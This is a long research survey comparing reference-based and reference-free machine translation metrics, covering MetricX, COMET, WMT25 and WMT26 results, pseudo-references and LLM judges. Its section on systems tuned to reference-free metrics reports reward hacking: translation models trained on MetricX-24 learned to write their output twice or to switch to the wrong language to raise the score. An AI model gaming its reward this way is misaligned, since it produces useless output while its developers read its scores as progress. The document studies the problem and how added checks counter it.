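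An unrelated source leaves a third of the total score unchanged (the part based only on the reference), while an unrelated reference leaves only a ninth unchanged (the part based only on the source). If all four scores start at the overall average of 0.85 and the affected ones fall equally far in both tests, the weights alone would make the effect of an unrelated reference larger by 0.85 × (1/3 − 1/9), or 0.19. The actual difference was 0.20, so the fixed weights may account for nearly all of it.

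MetricX-24's average combines translation directions with different results. For translations into English, the reference effect was 1.68 times the source effect. For translations out of English, the two effects were almost equal, and the source had the larger effect in four of the six directions. Gain and colleagues suggest that the metric may rely on whichever text is in English, but testing this would require language pairs without English.

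In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained the metric of that name on a mixture of examples with and without references, so that it could learn to give bad references little weight. On a Chinese–English test with poor references, this raised its accuracy in choosing the better of two translations from 54.5% to 55.0%. With better references for the same test, accuracy rose by only 0.04 percentage points. They had hoped for a larger gain when references were poor, and the results fit that pattern, but the gain is small and they trained each version only once.

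They also trained the metric to give a perfect score to any output identical to the reference, which brings back the assumption that the reference is the best attainable answer. The training only partly worked. In their tests, the finished metric scored the reference above a system's translation only 75% of the time, so, like COMET, it can rate a model's translation higher than the human reference.

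### The source as the authority

Gain and colleagues base their standard on *adequacy*, the degree to which a translation preserves the meaning of its source. A reference shows one way to preserve that meaning, and it may specify details that the source leaves open. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. If the reference makes it Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity will differ from the reference but be more faithful to the source. An output and a reference can also agree on a reading that the source does not support, and a metric that compares only those two texts cannot detect this.

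They conclude that reference-free scoring should be the main way to measure adequacy, even when a reference is available, and that hybrid metrics should treat the reference as supporting evidence.

The definition specifies what a metric should measure, but not which text gives the best evidence of it. A reference records how a person understood the source, sometimes using context missing from a single segment. Comparing two German texts may also be easier for a program than comparing German with English. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, found that language models judged translations more accurately when they had a reference, but adding the source sometimes made them less accurate. For example, GPT-3.5 ranked systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when given the reference and the translation, and 0.876 when also given the source.

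Gain and colleagues discuss these results but did not test language models themselves. In their view, leaving out the source because a judge uses it badly hides the weakness instead of fixing it. A judge can agree well with human scores on average and still miss errors that can be found only by checking the source. They also warn that a judge may still ignore the source when the reference is removed, and simply reward fluent text.

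Some evidence suggests that metrics can find errors without a reference. *ACES* (2023) tested metrics on pairs of correct and incorrect translations, and the reference-free metrics did at least as well as the reference-based ones. But the test set deliberately includes cases where the correct translation can be identified only from the source, so it does not represent ordinary evaluation.

An unrelated reference is also an extreme test. A real reference with a wrong name or a missing clause still conveys most of the source's meaning, so relying on it usually does far less harm. Training may have exaggerated the effect. The training data for both xCOMET and MetricX-24 included unrelated sentences presented as translations and labelled as very bad. Those sentences matched neither the source nor the reference, so the metrics may have learned to treat any mismatch as a sign of a bad translation,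 even when the reference is the unrelated text.

References of uneven quality can still be useful for ranking systems. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, found that mixing references from translation vendors of different quality can make metrics more successful. The replacement test therefore shows how much each metric depends on the reference, but not how often an ordinary reference error leads to a wrong result.

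## Reference-free metrics that preferred machine output

Gain and colleagues recommend measuring adequacy without a reference, so that human translators would not lose points for differing from another person's wording. Deutsch, Dror and Roth make the main theoretical case against reference-free metrics in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022). They argue that translators would still lose points, but for differing from a machine's wording, because every such metric has its own ideal output and scoring a text with the metric is much like comparing it with that ideal.

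### How a metric becomes a generator

A translation system gives each possible translation y of an input x a score, usually a probability, and searches for the y with the highest one. A reference-free metric M(x, y) also gives every pair of input and output a score, so the same kind of search turns it into a translation system:

g(x) = the y for which M(x, y) is highest

The search may be slow, but a highest-scoring output exists. Deutsch and colleagues draw three conclusions:

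1. According to the metric, the system that outputs g(x) is the best possible one, whatever people think of its work.
2. Other systems gain by writing like g(x).
3. A text that is better than g(x) still scores lower, because its improvements make it different.

Only the first conclusion follows from the definition. The other two depend on how the score changes as a text moves away from g(x), so they need evidence.

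A reference-based metric also has a highest-scoring text, often the reference itself. But a system doesn't have the reference while translating, so it cannot search for that text directly.

### The three metrics

**Prism-src** uses a translation model trained on many languages. Thompson and Post (2020) introduced it in *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*. The model reads the source and calculates the probability of each token of the translation, given the source and the tokens before it. For a translation of T tokens, the score is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

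Prism-src(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

**COMET-QE** is the reference-free version of COMET, also trained to predict human ratings.

**QuestEval** scores a summary by generating questions and answers from both the article and the summary, then measuring how many from each text it can answer correctly using the other. Questions from the summary test whether the article supports it, and questions from the article test how much of the article the summary covers. Deutsch and colleagues used a version that had learned from CNN/DailyMail references to give more weight to the article questions a reference would be likely to answer.

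### Searching for the best score

The researchers searched for each metric's highest-scoring output in a different way. For Prism-src, they translated the source with the metric's own translation model. For COMET-QE, they took the likeliest candidates from a strong Facebook system and kept the one that scored highest. For QuestEval, they built a summary from the article's own sentences, adding whichever one raised the score most.

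The searched outputs scored higher than those of every system entered in WMT 2019, and higher than the summaries by 16 and 25 models in two collections based on CNN/DailyMail. For German–English, the best entry had a COMET-QE score of 0.347, and reranking raised this to 0.478.

These outputs often scored no better than average on reference-based metrics, though. In one collection, the QuestEval summaries were among the worst on ROUGE-2.

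Some of the winning translations were plainly wrong. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a "mächtigen Kater". *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover", and the reference reads "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover". Prism-src's model produced "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat". The reference scored −1.6 and the model's translation scored −0.4. If the scores use natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.20 and 0.67 per token.

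Another example is the German idiom "mit Mann und Maus", which means "with everything they had". The literal translation, "And defended with man and mouse against Mainz", scored −0.4, while the reference, "And threw everything they had into our defense", scored −4.8. The reference may deserve part of the penalty here, since it leaves out Mainz.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* that newer metrics make the same kind of mistake with slang. One Chinese post asks how much something cost, using the word for "metre" as slang for money. xCOMET gave 0.880 to a translation that asked how many metres the person had bought.

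Across 1,444 translations of social media posts, CometKiwi gave the error-free ones the lowest average score, 0.532, perhaps because a correct translation of slang has to move away from the literal wording. It ranked the flawed translations in the right order, averaging 0.611 for minor errors, 0.603 for moderate ones and 0.569 for severe ones. Language models wrote all of these translations, so the result shows a bias towards literal wording, which can lower the scores of machine translations as much as human ones.

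### Were the human texts better?

Prism-src scored many translation systems above the human reference. For German–English, only one system scored below the reference. QuestEval scored nearly all the summarization models above the references. COMET-QE scored machine output above the references less often. Its training data included people's ratings of human translations, which Deutsch and colleagues suggest helped. Prism-src's model was trained on the same kind of data as the systems it scored, so it may have rewarded patterns they all shared.

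These rankings are mistakes only if the human texts were better than the machine output. Deutsch and colleagues thought this very likely but did not have anyone check. It is doubtful for the summaries, because the references were the CNN/DailyMail bullet points, which OpenAI's labelers rated lower than three sentences copied from the article. ROUGE compares summaries with the same bullet points, so the low ROUGE-2 scores are weak evidence that the QuestEval summaries were bad.

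The case is stronger for translation. Toral's two translators rated the German–English reference about as good as the best model's output, so it is hard to believe that almost every system in the contest translated better than the reference.

*Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) collected human judgments of five English versions of investor documents from 33 Japanese companies. A reference-free metric favoured a conventional machine translation system, but experts and users gave their highest ratings to a language model that had received instructions about purpose, audience and style. They rated its translations above even the companies' official human translations. The metric used only the source text and the translation, so it could not reward the model for following instructions that appeared in neither.

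### Similarity to a pseudo-reference

To test the second conclusion, Deutsch and colleagues treated each metric's best output as a *pseudo-reference*, a machine-made text used in place of a human reference. They used an ordinary reference-based metric to score every system by its similarity to this text, then compared the results with the reference-free scores.

| Reference-free metric | Measure of similarity to its pseudo-reference | Average correlation across systems |
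|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | BERTScore | 0.95 |
| COMET-QE | BERTScore | 0.92 |
| QuestEval | QAEval, which asks questions about the reference | 0.88 |

They conclude that using one of these metrics is roughly equivalent to scoring against a pseudo-reference written by a machine. If so, a person who writes something better than the pseudo-reference can lose points for differing from it, just as a second translator can lose points for correct wording that differs from the first's.

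A high correlation doesn't prove this, because good translations tend to resemble one another, so both scores could simply reflect quality. If quality were all they had in common, the correlation between them would be the product of each one's correlation with quality. *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of about 0.86 between Prism-src and human ratings at WMT 2019. Shared quality could then explain a correlation of at most about 0.86, but the observed correlation was 0.95.

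The difference suggests that the scores also share something else, such as the model's typical phrasing. But the comparison is rough, because Agrawal and colleagues left out systems with extreme ratings, which usually lowers correlations, and because human ratings measure quality imperfectly.

### Every scoring rule has a maximum

The formal argument alone does not show that a metric is biased towards machines. An MQM annotator also judges a translation from the input and the output, so the annotator's score is a function of the same form and has a maximum too, but this does not make MQM biased towards machines. A metric's bias depends on how far its highest-scoring text is from a good one.

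A short derivation makes this precise. Let Q(y) be the true quality of a text for a given input, and let e(y) be the metric's error, so that M(y) = Q(y) + e(y). Call the metric's highest-scoring text y* and the best text y°. Since M(y*) is at least M(y°),

Q(y°) − Q(y*) ≤ e(y*) − e(y°)

If a metric's score is always within ε of a text's true quality, the text it scores highest is at most 2ε worse than the best possible text. Picking the text that an accurate metric scores highest would therefore produce good translations, and the objection would no longer matter.

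But the bound holds only if the metric is accurate for every possible text. Meta-evaluation measures errors on the outputs of ordinary systems, while a search can produce texts unlike any that people have rated. The "powerful cat" shows how large the error can be on such texts.

Developers can also optimize a reference-based metric without a human reference, so the difference between reference-based and reference-free metrics is one of degree. In *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding, a system generates many candidates, scores each one using the others as pseudo-references, and outputs the candidate with the best average score.

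### A middling translator as judge

Agrawal and colleagues had already considered a version of the objection, asking why a model that can score translations reliably shouldn't be used to translate. They answered that the model may be too large or slow and, more interestingly, that it can recognize a better translation than it would have written.

Researchers trained a larger version of Prism's model and compared its own translations with the WMT 2019 entries. Its translations ranked around the middle by BLEU score for most of the languages they checked. Used as a metric, the model did about as well as BLEU. It correctly ordered 88% of the 885 pairs of systems with significantly different human ratings, compared with 87% for BLEU. It also put more pairs in the wrong order, 61 compared with BLEU's 37, because it left fewer undecided.

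They checked for bias by measuring how similar each system's output was to the model's own translation. A biased model should rank the most similar system too high and the least similar one too low. The model made errors in both directions, so they found no evidence of strong bias.

The test may have included no systems similar enough for the model to favour, because the model's multilingual training made its output unlike most of the entries. The test also compared only machine translation systems, so it cannot show how the model would score human translations.

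Agrawal and colleagues also tried an English–German model similar to the winner of the 2019 contest. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.913, compared with 0.730 for a multilingual model and 0.806 for BLEU. A bias towards similar systems would do little harm here and might even help, since the systems most like the model were probably also among the best.

Deutsch and colleagues reply that their correlations show the bias exists, and that Agrawal and colleagues showed only that it had not visibly harmed the rankings. Both findings can be true because all the systems in a contest may gain about equally from resembling a machine's text, which would leave their order unchanged but still put a human translator at a disadvantage.

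Thompson and Post found some support for the third conclusion, that a metric has trouble scoring texts better than those it can produce. Comparing outputs with a human reference instead of the source made their model's scores more accurate in every language pair except German–Czech, the only pair in which the model translated better than the best WMT entry. They inferred that the model could score weaker systems well without references but that references helped it score stronger ones. This evidence is limited because the exception is a single language pair.

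### Diagnosis instead of ranking

Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free metrics only to diagnose what a system does, never to show that one system is better than another. For example, a summary's probability under a language model is a useful sign of fluency, but optimizing for it would be pointless because the language model itself would get the best score. They advise spending money on human references where possible, but admit that they have no alternative for qualities such as faithfulness, which references do little to measure.

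Part of this advice rests on their view that research should aim for text like a person's. Reference-based metrics at least push systems in that direction. That goal made sense while people wrote better than machines, but Kim and colleagues argue that this is no longer true in translation, where human references ranked first in none of the three language pairs they tallied for 2024. If the best text no longer comes from people, similarity to human writing is a poor goal as well.

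References can still supply useful information. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that MetricX-24's scores depend partly on a translation's length, and that this effect is weaker, but still present, when the metric has a reference. This is plausibly because the reference indicates how long a good translation should be.

### Systems tuned to reference-free metrics

The warning about optimization has held up better than the blanket advice against ranking. Developers now use reference-free metrics to build translation systems, and optimizing the score more directly seems to do more damage.

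Selecting training data is a mild use of reference-free metrics. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of ten million, chosen either at random or by one of three such metrics. For English–Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the examples it had selected, as Deutsch and colleagues would predict. But the selections also seemed to improve the translations. BLEU, which was not used to choose the data, rose from 21.7 with random examples to 26.2 with those chosen by CometKiwi.

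Using a metric to choose among finished translations is riskier. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) supplied the human ratings that the 2022 study lacked. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro generated 128 candidates for each sentence, and a metric picked one. This selection would inflate the chosen translation's score even if all the candidates were equally good. With independent, normally distributed errors, the highest of 128 scores lies on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the true quality.

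In professional-style MQM ratings across six language pairs, translations picked using a single metric were generally no better than the model's ordinary output, whether the metric was reference-free or was a reference-based one used in MBR decoding. For English–Malayalam, the translations picked by MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, were significantly worse than the ordinary output.

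Other metrics did not show the problem. Choosing outputs with MetricX-QE raised the average score given by the largest xCOMET model across 14 language pairs from 82.3 to 84.4. Metrics with similar training probably share some of their errors, so checking a tuned system with a second metric can be misleading. Averaging the rankings of many metrics worked better, and human raters scored the outputs chosen by the best such combination significantly higher than the ordinary output.

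In the same ratings, Gemini's ordinary output scored higher than the human references in all six language pairs, which undercuts the assumption that human texts are better. Kovacs and colleagues say either the references were poor or the model had reached human parity. However, only one person rated each translation.

Reinforcement learning puts the most pressure on a metric, because it repeatedly changes the model in whatever way raises the score. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that when the reward came only from COMET-type metrics, BLEU fell rapidly as the model began to produce vague paraphrases or copy words from the source. The remedy was to add BLEU, which requires references, to the reward. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) instead combines CometKiwi with LaBSE, a model that compares the meaning of sentences across languages, to guard against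 fluent but unfaithful translations.

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained translation models using the reference-free mode of MetricX-24 as the reward. One small model learned to write its translation twice in every output. MetricX-24 accepts input with or without a reference, and it apparently treated the second copy as a reference that the first matched perfectly.

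A larger model, LLaMAX3-8B, exposed a different weakness when it began to write in the wrong language. The researchers then added two checks to the reward. One gave the lowest possible score to any output in the wrong language, and the other measured how well the words of the source and the translation matched, to discourage omissions and additions.

| Reward used in training | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
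|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX-24 alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX-24 and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX-24 and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The BLEU and xCOMET scores are for translations from seven languages. Outputs in the wrong language got the minimum xCOMET score. The human references averaged 62 tokens.

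The wrong-language failure comes partly from a flaw in how the researchers set up the task. MetricX-24 received the source and the translation but not the name of the target language, so its scores could not account for which language they wanted. The third row, with only the language check, shows a subtler problem. xCOMET rose by five points while BLEU fell by three, and the outputs were still much longer than the references. Someone relying on xCOMET alone would have chosen this version over the one with both checks.

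With both checks, optimizing a reference-free metric did produce better translations. In a blind comparison, annotators preferred the final model to the original by 42% to 24% for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and by 51% to 10% for English–Kannada, and called the rest ties.

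## Do the two kinds of score agree? The WMT25 evaluation task

When someone is choosing between a reference-based and a reference-free metric, whether either ranks translation systems as people do matters more than whether the two metrics rank them in the same order. Either kind of agreement is only weak evidence of the other. In this invented case, people and two metrics score three systems.

| System | People (0 to 100) | Reference-based metric | Reference-free metric |
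|---|---|---|---|
| A, idiomatic | 90 | 40 | 0.70 |
| B, in between | 80 | 45 | 0.75 |
| C, literal | 70 | 50 | 0.80 |

Both metrics produce the same order, which is the reverse of the one people chose. This could happen if the reference translator kept close to the source's wording and the reference-free metric also gives literal translations higher scores.

Two fairly accurate metrics can also disagree. If one ranks the systems B, A, C and another ranks them A, C, B, each matches people on two of the three pairs, but they match each other on only one (A above C). In general, two metrics match each other when both are right or both are wrong. If they match people on shares a and b of the pairs, and there are no ties, their agreement with each other lies between

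|a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|

### How the task worked

Each year WMT tests metrics against its annotators' ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with translations from around 20 systems for each pair. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the pairs. English–Italian had none by design, and the English–Maasai references arrived too late.

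The ratings covered both human and machine translations, but the average results do not separate the two, so they cannot reveal a bias against human writing.

At the system level, the task used *soft pairwise accuracy*. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they favour the first system. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second number, and the score for the pair is 1 minus the difference between the two. If the human ratings give 0.95 and the metric gives 0.60, the score is 0.65. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would score the pair as 1, because the human ratings and the metric both rank the same system higher.

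Segment accuracy is based on pairs of translations of the same passage. A metric gets a pair right if it gives a higher score to the translation that people scored higher, or if its scores tie where people gave equal scores. Many metrics almost never produce two identical scores, so the organizers treat small differences as ties and choose the cut-off that gives each metric its highest accuracy.

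Chance on this measure is lower than 0.5. The organizers included a dummy metric that uses only the source, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score and always predicts a tie. Its accuracy was 0.193, which suggests that the human scores were tied on about 19% of the pairs. A metric that ordered each pair at random and never predicted a tie would score about 0.40.

### Matched metrics with and without references

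The task included three families of metrics in versions with and without a reference. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3. MetricX-25 is the successor to MetricX-24. COMET22 and COMETKiwi22 are metrics from 2022 trained on the same human ratings. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The last column leaves out translation systems whose developers may have tuned them to metrics.

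| Metric | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level | System level, no tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.840 |
| TASER-No-Ref | no | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.836 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 | 0.749 |
| MetricX-25-QE | no | 0.681 | 0.524 | 0.747 |
| COMET22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
| COMETKiwi22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
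| GEMBA-V2 | no | 0.811 | 0.533 | 0.819 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.789 |

In all three families, the version with a reference agreed better with human ratings at both levels. At the system level, the gain ranged from 0.013 for TASER to 0.183 for the COMET metrics. However, GPT-4.1 had the highest system-level score without using a reference. The organizers' tests found no significant difference between it and TASER-Ref.

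The reference may not account for all of TASER's gain. The version designed to use references also scored the two language pairs that had none, and it still outperformed the other version, by 0.028 at the system level and 0.035 at the segment level. Something else, such as a different prompt, probably explains part of the gain, but two language pairs are too few to tell how much.

The two MetricX-25 versions in the table are also separately trained models. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test by scoring WMT 2024 translations twice with one hybrid model, once with the reference and once without. Adding the reference changed segment-level accuracy by −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points and system-level accuracy by −0.7 to +1.3. The hybrid did worse with the reference only for English–Spanish, where WMT's annotators had ranked the human translation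 eighth of 15. A poor reference may explain this, but the middling English–German references still helped slightly.

References seemed more useful to TASER for spotting disastrous translations, such as those in the wrong alphabet or dialect. Lavie and colleagues checked how well each metric picked out translations that the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, TASER's F1 was 56% with a reference and 23% without, compared with 86% for a second annotator. TASER did better with a reference in all six languages they examined, though by only one point in Arabic. The reference made almost no difference for MetricX-25.

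None of these figures directly measures how often reference-based and reference-free scores agree. The correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 that Deutsch and colleagues found don't measure this either, because they compared reference-free scores with similarity to a machine's text, not a person's. The bounds above do limit how often the scores could have agreed. By ordinary pairwise accuracy, chrF matched human judgments on 78.3% of system pairs and COMETKiwi22 on 51.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 27% of pairs, ignoring ties. The two versions of TASER, at 84.6% and 82.8%, could have agreed on anywhere from 67% to 98%.

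### Why did simple overlap do so well?

YiSi-1, which compares embeddings of words much as BERTScore does, had the highest segment accuracy, and chrF, which counts only shared runs of characters, came second. Trained metrics had done better in other recent years. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and say it needs more analysis. They suggest it may reflect changes in the test, which used deliberately difficult texts, longer and therefore fewer passages, and a wider range of languages and translation quality.

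They first checked whether soft pairwise accuracy was responsible. Replacing it with ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed the scores, so it was not.

A larger part of the explanation was that some developers had used automatic metrics to train their translation systems, for instance as a reward. WMT's organizers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that an automatic ranking could favour systems that choose among candidate translations by quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding. Lavie and colleagues therefore repeated the system-level test with only the systems unlikely to have been tuned to automatic metrics, mostly general language models and public translation services.

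COMET22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 while chrF stayed almost the same, which reduced chrF's lead from 0.080 to 0.016. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

Removing the tuned systems also nearly eliminated the benefit of references for two of the three families. MetricX-25's gain at the system level fell from 0.046 to 0.002, and TASER's from 0.013 to 0.004. For MetricX-25, the reference seems to have helped mainly by limiting the damage from tuned systems. That makes sense if developers tuned to reference-free scores, which they can compute for any text, and could not see the test references. Lavie and colleagues did not repeat the segment-level test without the tuned systems. In the original segment-level test, TASER had gained more from references than at the system level.

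COMETKiwi22 remained weak, at 0.551. Another of the organizers' dummy metrics, which uses only the translation, scored 0.684 on the same systems. Tuning therefore cannot be the main reason for COMETKiwi22's poor result.

How well the overlap metrics performed also depended on the quality of the references. Lavie and colleagues compared the five language pairs in which annotators had ranked the human translation alone in first place with three in which it had ranked around tenth (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German). System-level agreement was lower in the second group by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.152 for chrF, but by only 0.043 for COMET22. For several language models that judged without references, it was higher by as much as 0.20.

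The two groups also differ in language. The good references included Icelandic, Estonian and Egyptian Arabic, while the weak ones were in Russian, Chinese and German, which small language models handle much better. The models that gained the most were indeed small ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 lost 0.030. The drop for chrF is better evidence that reference quality had an effect, since chrF doesn't rely on knowledge of any language. Even so, the systems in the group with weak references may have been closer in quality and so harder to rank.

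The language models' low segment accuracy may partly reflect coarse scoring. If a model gives two translations the same score, such as 85 out of 100, it is marked wrong whenever people preferred one of them. Claude 4 scored 0.833 at the system level but only 0.352 at the segment level, which is worse than random ordering. Averaging over many segments reveals small preferences, which would explain why the same models rank systems so well.

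GEMBA-V2's result supports this explanation. The metric prompts GPT-4.1-mini ten times to mark errors in each segment and combines the ten scores (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025, *GEMBA V2*), which should produce far fewer ties. Its segment accuracy was 0.533, compared with 0.489 for the full-sized GPT-4.1 prompted once. But marking errors instead of giving a single score could also have helped.

### Earlier and later comparisons

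References had looked less useful on earlier data. *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (Kasai et al., 2022) ranked text generators and metrics together, and found that COMET-QE, a reference-free metric, agreed with human ratings of translations better than any metric given a single reference. *Is Reference Necessary in the Evaluation of NLG Systems?* (Sheng et al., 2024) compared the two kinds of metric on eight datasets from several tasks. The reference-free metrics generally correlated better with human judgment, but their performance varied with the task and the quality of the texts. Junczys-Dowmunt reports that GEMBA-V2, which needs no reference, also had the highest average correlation on the WMT 2024 translations with MQM ratings.

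WMT25 partly agrees with these results, because the best system-level score still came from a metric without a reference. But small trained metrics ranked lower than before. In 2022 a reference-free COMET metric beat every metric that used one reference, while in 2025 the closely related COMETKiwi22 lost to a metric that counts shared characters.

In 2026 the language models also led at the segment level. *Hy-MT3*, a 2026 report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces WMT's results for eight priority language pairs.

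| Metric | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | yes | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET22 | yes | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi22 | no | 0.724 | 0.426 |

The segment-level figures are not comparable with those from 2025. The new measure correlates the metric's score differences with the annotators' for pairs of translations that annotators saw on the same screen. Giving two translations the same score no longer automatically counts as an error, which may have helped language models used as judges. WMT had also replaced references written from scratch with post-edited and machine-made ones, so chrF now measured closeness to texts that had begun as machine output.

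The results show that a strong language model can judge translations better without a reference than older metrics can with one. The table does not compare the same language model with and without a reference, so it is unclear whether a reference would have helped it.

### Building references out of machine translations

Ten language pairs in WMT's 2026 translation task had no human reference of any kind. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built pseudo-references for them, and for six other pairs that had some human references to compare with. The procedure had four steps:

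1. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, translated 3,277 documents. Most of the models used several prompts, which gave up to 26 candidates per document.
2. MetricX-24 and two metrics from the COMET family scored every candidate without a reference.
3. A program used the scores to select one candidate per document.
4. GPT-5.5 corrected the selected text where its score was especially poor. The final set contains 29 corrected documents.

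The first version of the selector, which combined the rankings from MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, chose a text in the wrong language for about 145 documents. Most of these texts were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. For Belarusian, the selector chose the wrong language in 63 of 198 documents. MetricX-24 had rewarded the same mistake when researchers used it to train translation models.

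Kanojia and colleagues tried choosing among the top three candidates by their similarity to one another, but dozens of wrong-language texts remained. Candidates in the same wrong language resemble each other and so raise each other's scores.

A penalty worked better. The final selector gives each candidate the score

F = z − 3p

where z is how many standard deviations the candidate's MetricX-24 score is above the average for that document, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. If a language-identification program thinks the text is in the wrong language, p is its confidence, from 0 to 1. Otherwise p is zero. With this penalty, the selector chose no texts that the program identified as wrong-language. Without it, the average MetricX-24 score would have been only 0.05 points better on the 25-point scale, and 162 selected documents would have been in the wrong language according to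 the same program, which sometimes mistakes Indonesian for Malay.

They based the score on MetricX-24 alone after testing the three metrics on human ratings from WMT25. MetricX-24's rankings of systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.29 with human rankings, compared with 0.17 for CometKiwi-XL and 0.12 for xCOMET-XL. Given two translations of the same segment, each metric picked the better one only 56% to 58% of the time.

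Yet across the 2026 candidates, the three metrics' scores correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87. Kanojia and colleagues explain that the metrics agree on which translations are usable but not on how to rank them. The selector mostly chooses among usable translations, so the high correlations were not evidence that it would choose well.

### Can the pseudo-references replace human ones?

Pseudo-references appear to work as well as human references for ranking systems with chrF. Kanojia and colleagues took 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch, and ranked 30 systems by their chrF scores against each kind of reference. The Kendall correlation with the annotators' ranking was 0.83 using the pseudo-references and 0.82 using the human ones, a difference of about two of the 435 pairs of systems.

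Across all 16 language pairs and 38 systems, the correlation with the annotators' ranking was lower, at 0.63. Kanojia and colleagues did not test whether the pseudo-references rank systems as well as human references would, either in the ten pairs without human references or with a neural metric. Those ten pairs include Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian, where some documents may have had no good candidate.

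The pseudo-references were often poor translations. WMT's annotators scored them along with the other entries. Those the selector had taken from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within two points of the strongest systems on a 100-point scale, but those taken from an open model specialized in translation scored 14 to 17 points below those systems. The second group of documents was apparently no harder to translate, since Gemini's own translations scored about the same in both groups.

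A 17-point gap is large. Under the guidelines in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a translation scoring 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, while one scoring 45 to 60 needs substantial revision before it is usable. More than half of the selected texts came from open models, so the metrics often failed to select a better candidate. The selected texts still worked well for ranking systems. Similarly, the paraphrased German references made BLEU more accurate, although people rated them lower as translations.

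Two rankings can agree well overall even if one of them favors a single system. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the pseudo-references and had the highest chrF score against them, but it came eighth in the annotators' ranking. The 30-system comparison used the human translations only as references, so it could not measure how a human translator would score against the pseudo-references.

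## LLM judges with and without a reference

The 2026 WMT results don't show whether a reference would have improved the language models that judged well without one. Researchers have tested this on other kinds of writing by running the same judge with and without a reference. References mostly helped weak judges and made little difference to strong ones, with a large exception in open-ended writing. There is less evidence on whether these judges score human writing fairly, because most of the tests compare only machine-written texts.

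### How to run a judge

A researcher can ask an LLM judge to rate one text or to choose between two. *MILE-RefHumEval* (Srun, Rastin and colleagues, 2026) gives prompts for both. For a choice, the prompt contains a question and two answers, and the judge names the better one or calls them equal. For a rating of a news summary, the prompt contains the article and the summary, defines coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and asks for a score from 1 to 5 on each. Seven models answer independently, and a program takes the majority vote or the average rating.

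*Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the order of two texts can change which one a judge prefers. Researchers therefore often show each pair in both orders and average the results. A judge that always picks the first text will then agree with people exactly half the time. Rating texts one at a time avoids the effect of order, but coarse scores can hide small differences, as they may have at WMT25.

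These prompts contain no reference. If a researcher adds one, the judge can use it as information about what a good answer would contain, or as the standard that an output has to match. An output can be rated better than the reference only if the judge uses the reference as information. Suppose the reference for "Il pleut des cordes" is "It is pouring with rain". If the judge can't interpret the idiom, the reference can supply its meaning, so that the judge rejects "It is raining with ropes" and accepts "The rain is coming down in sheets". A judge prompted to reward similarity to the reference may still mark the second translation down for its wording.

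### Comparing judges with and without references

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested both uses on 11 openly available models. The judges chose between two responses to an instruction, seeing each pair in both orders. The pairs came from five datasets in which people had already picked the better response. GPT-4o, which the researchers considered stronger than any of the 11 judges, wrote the references.

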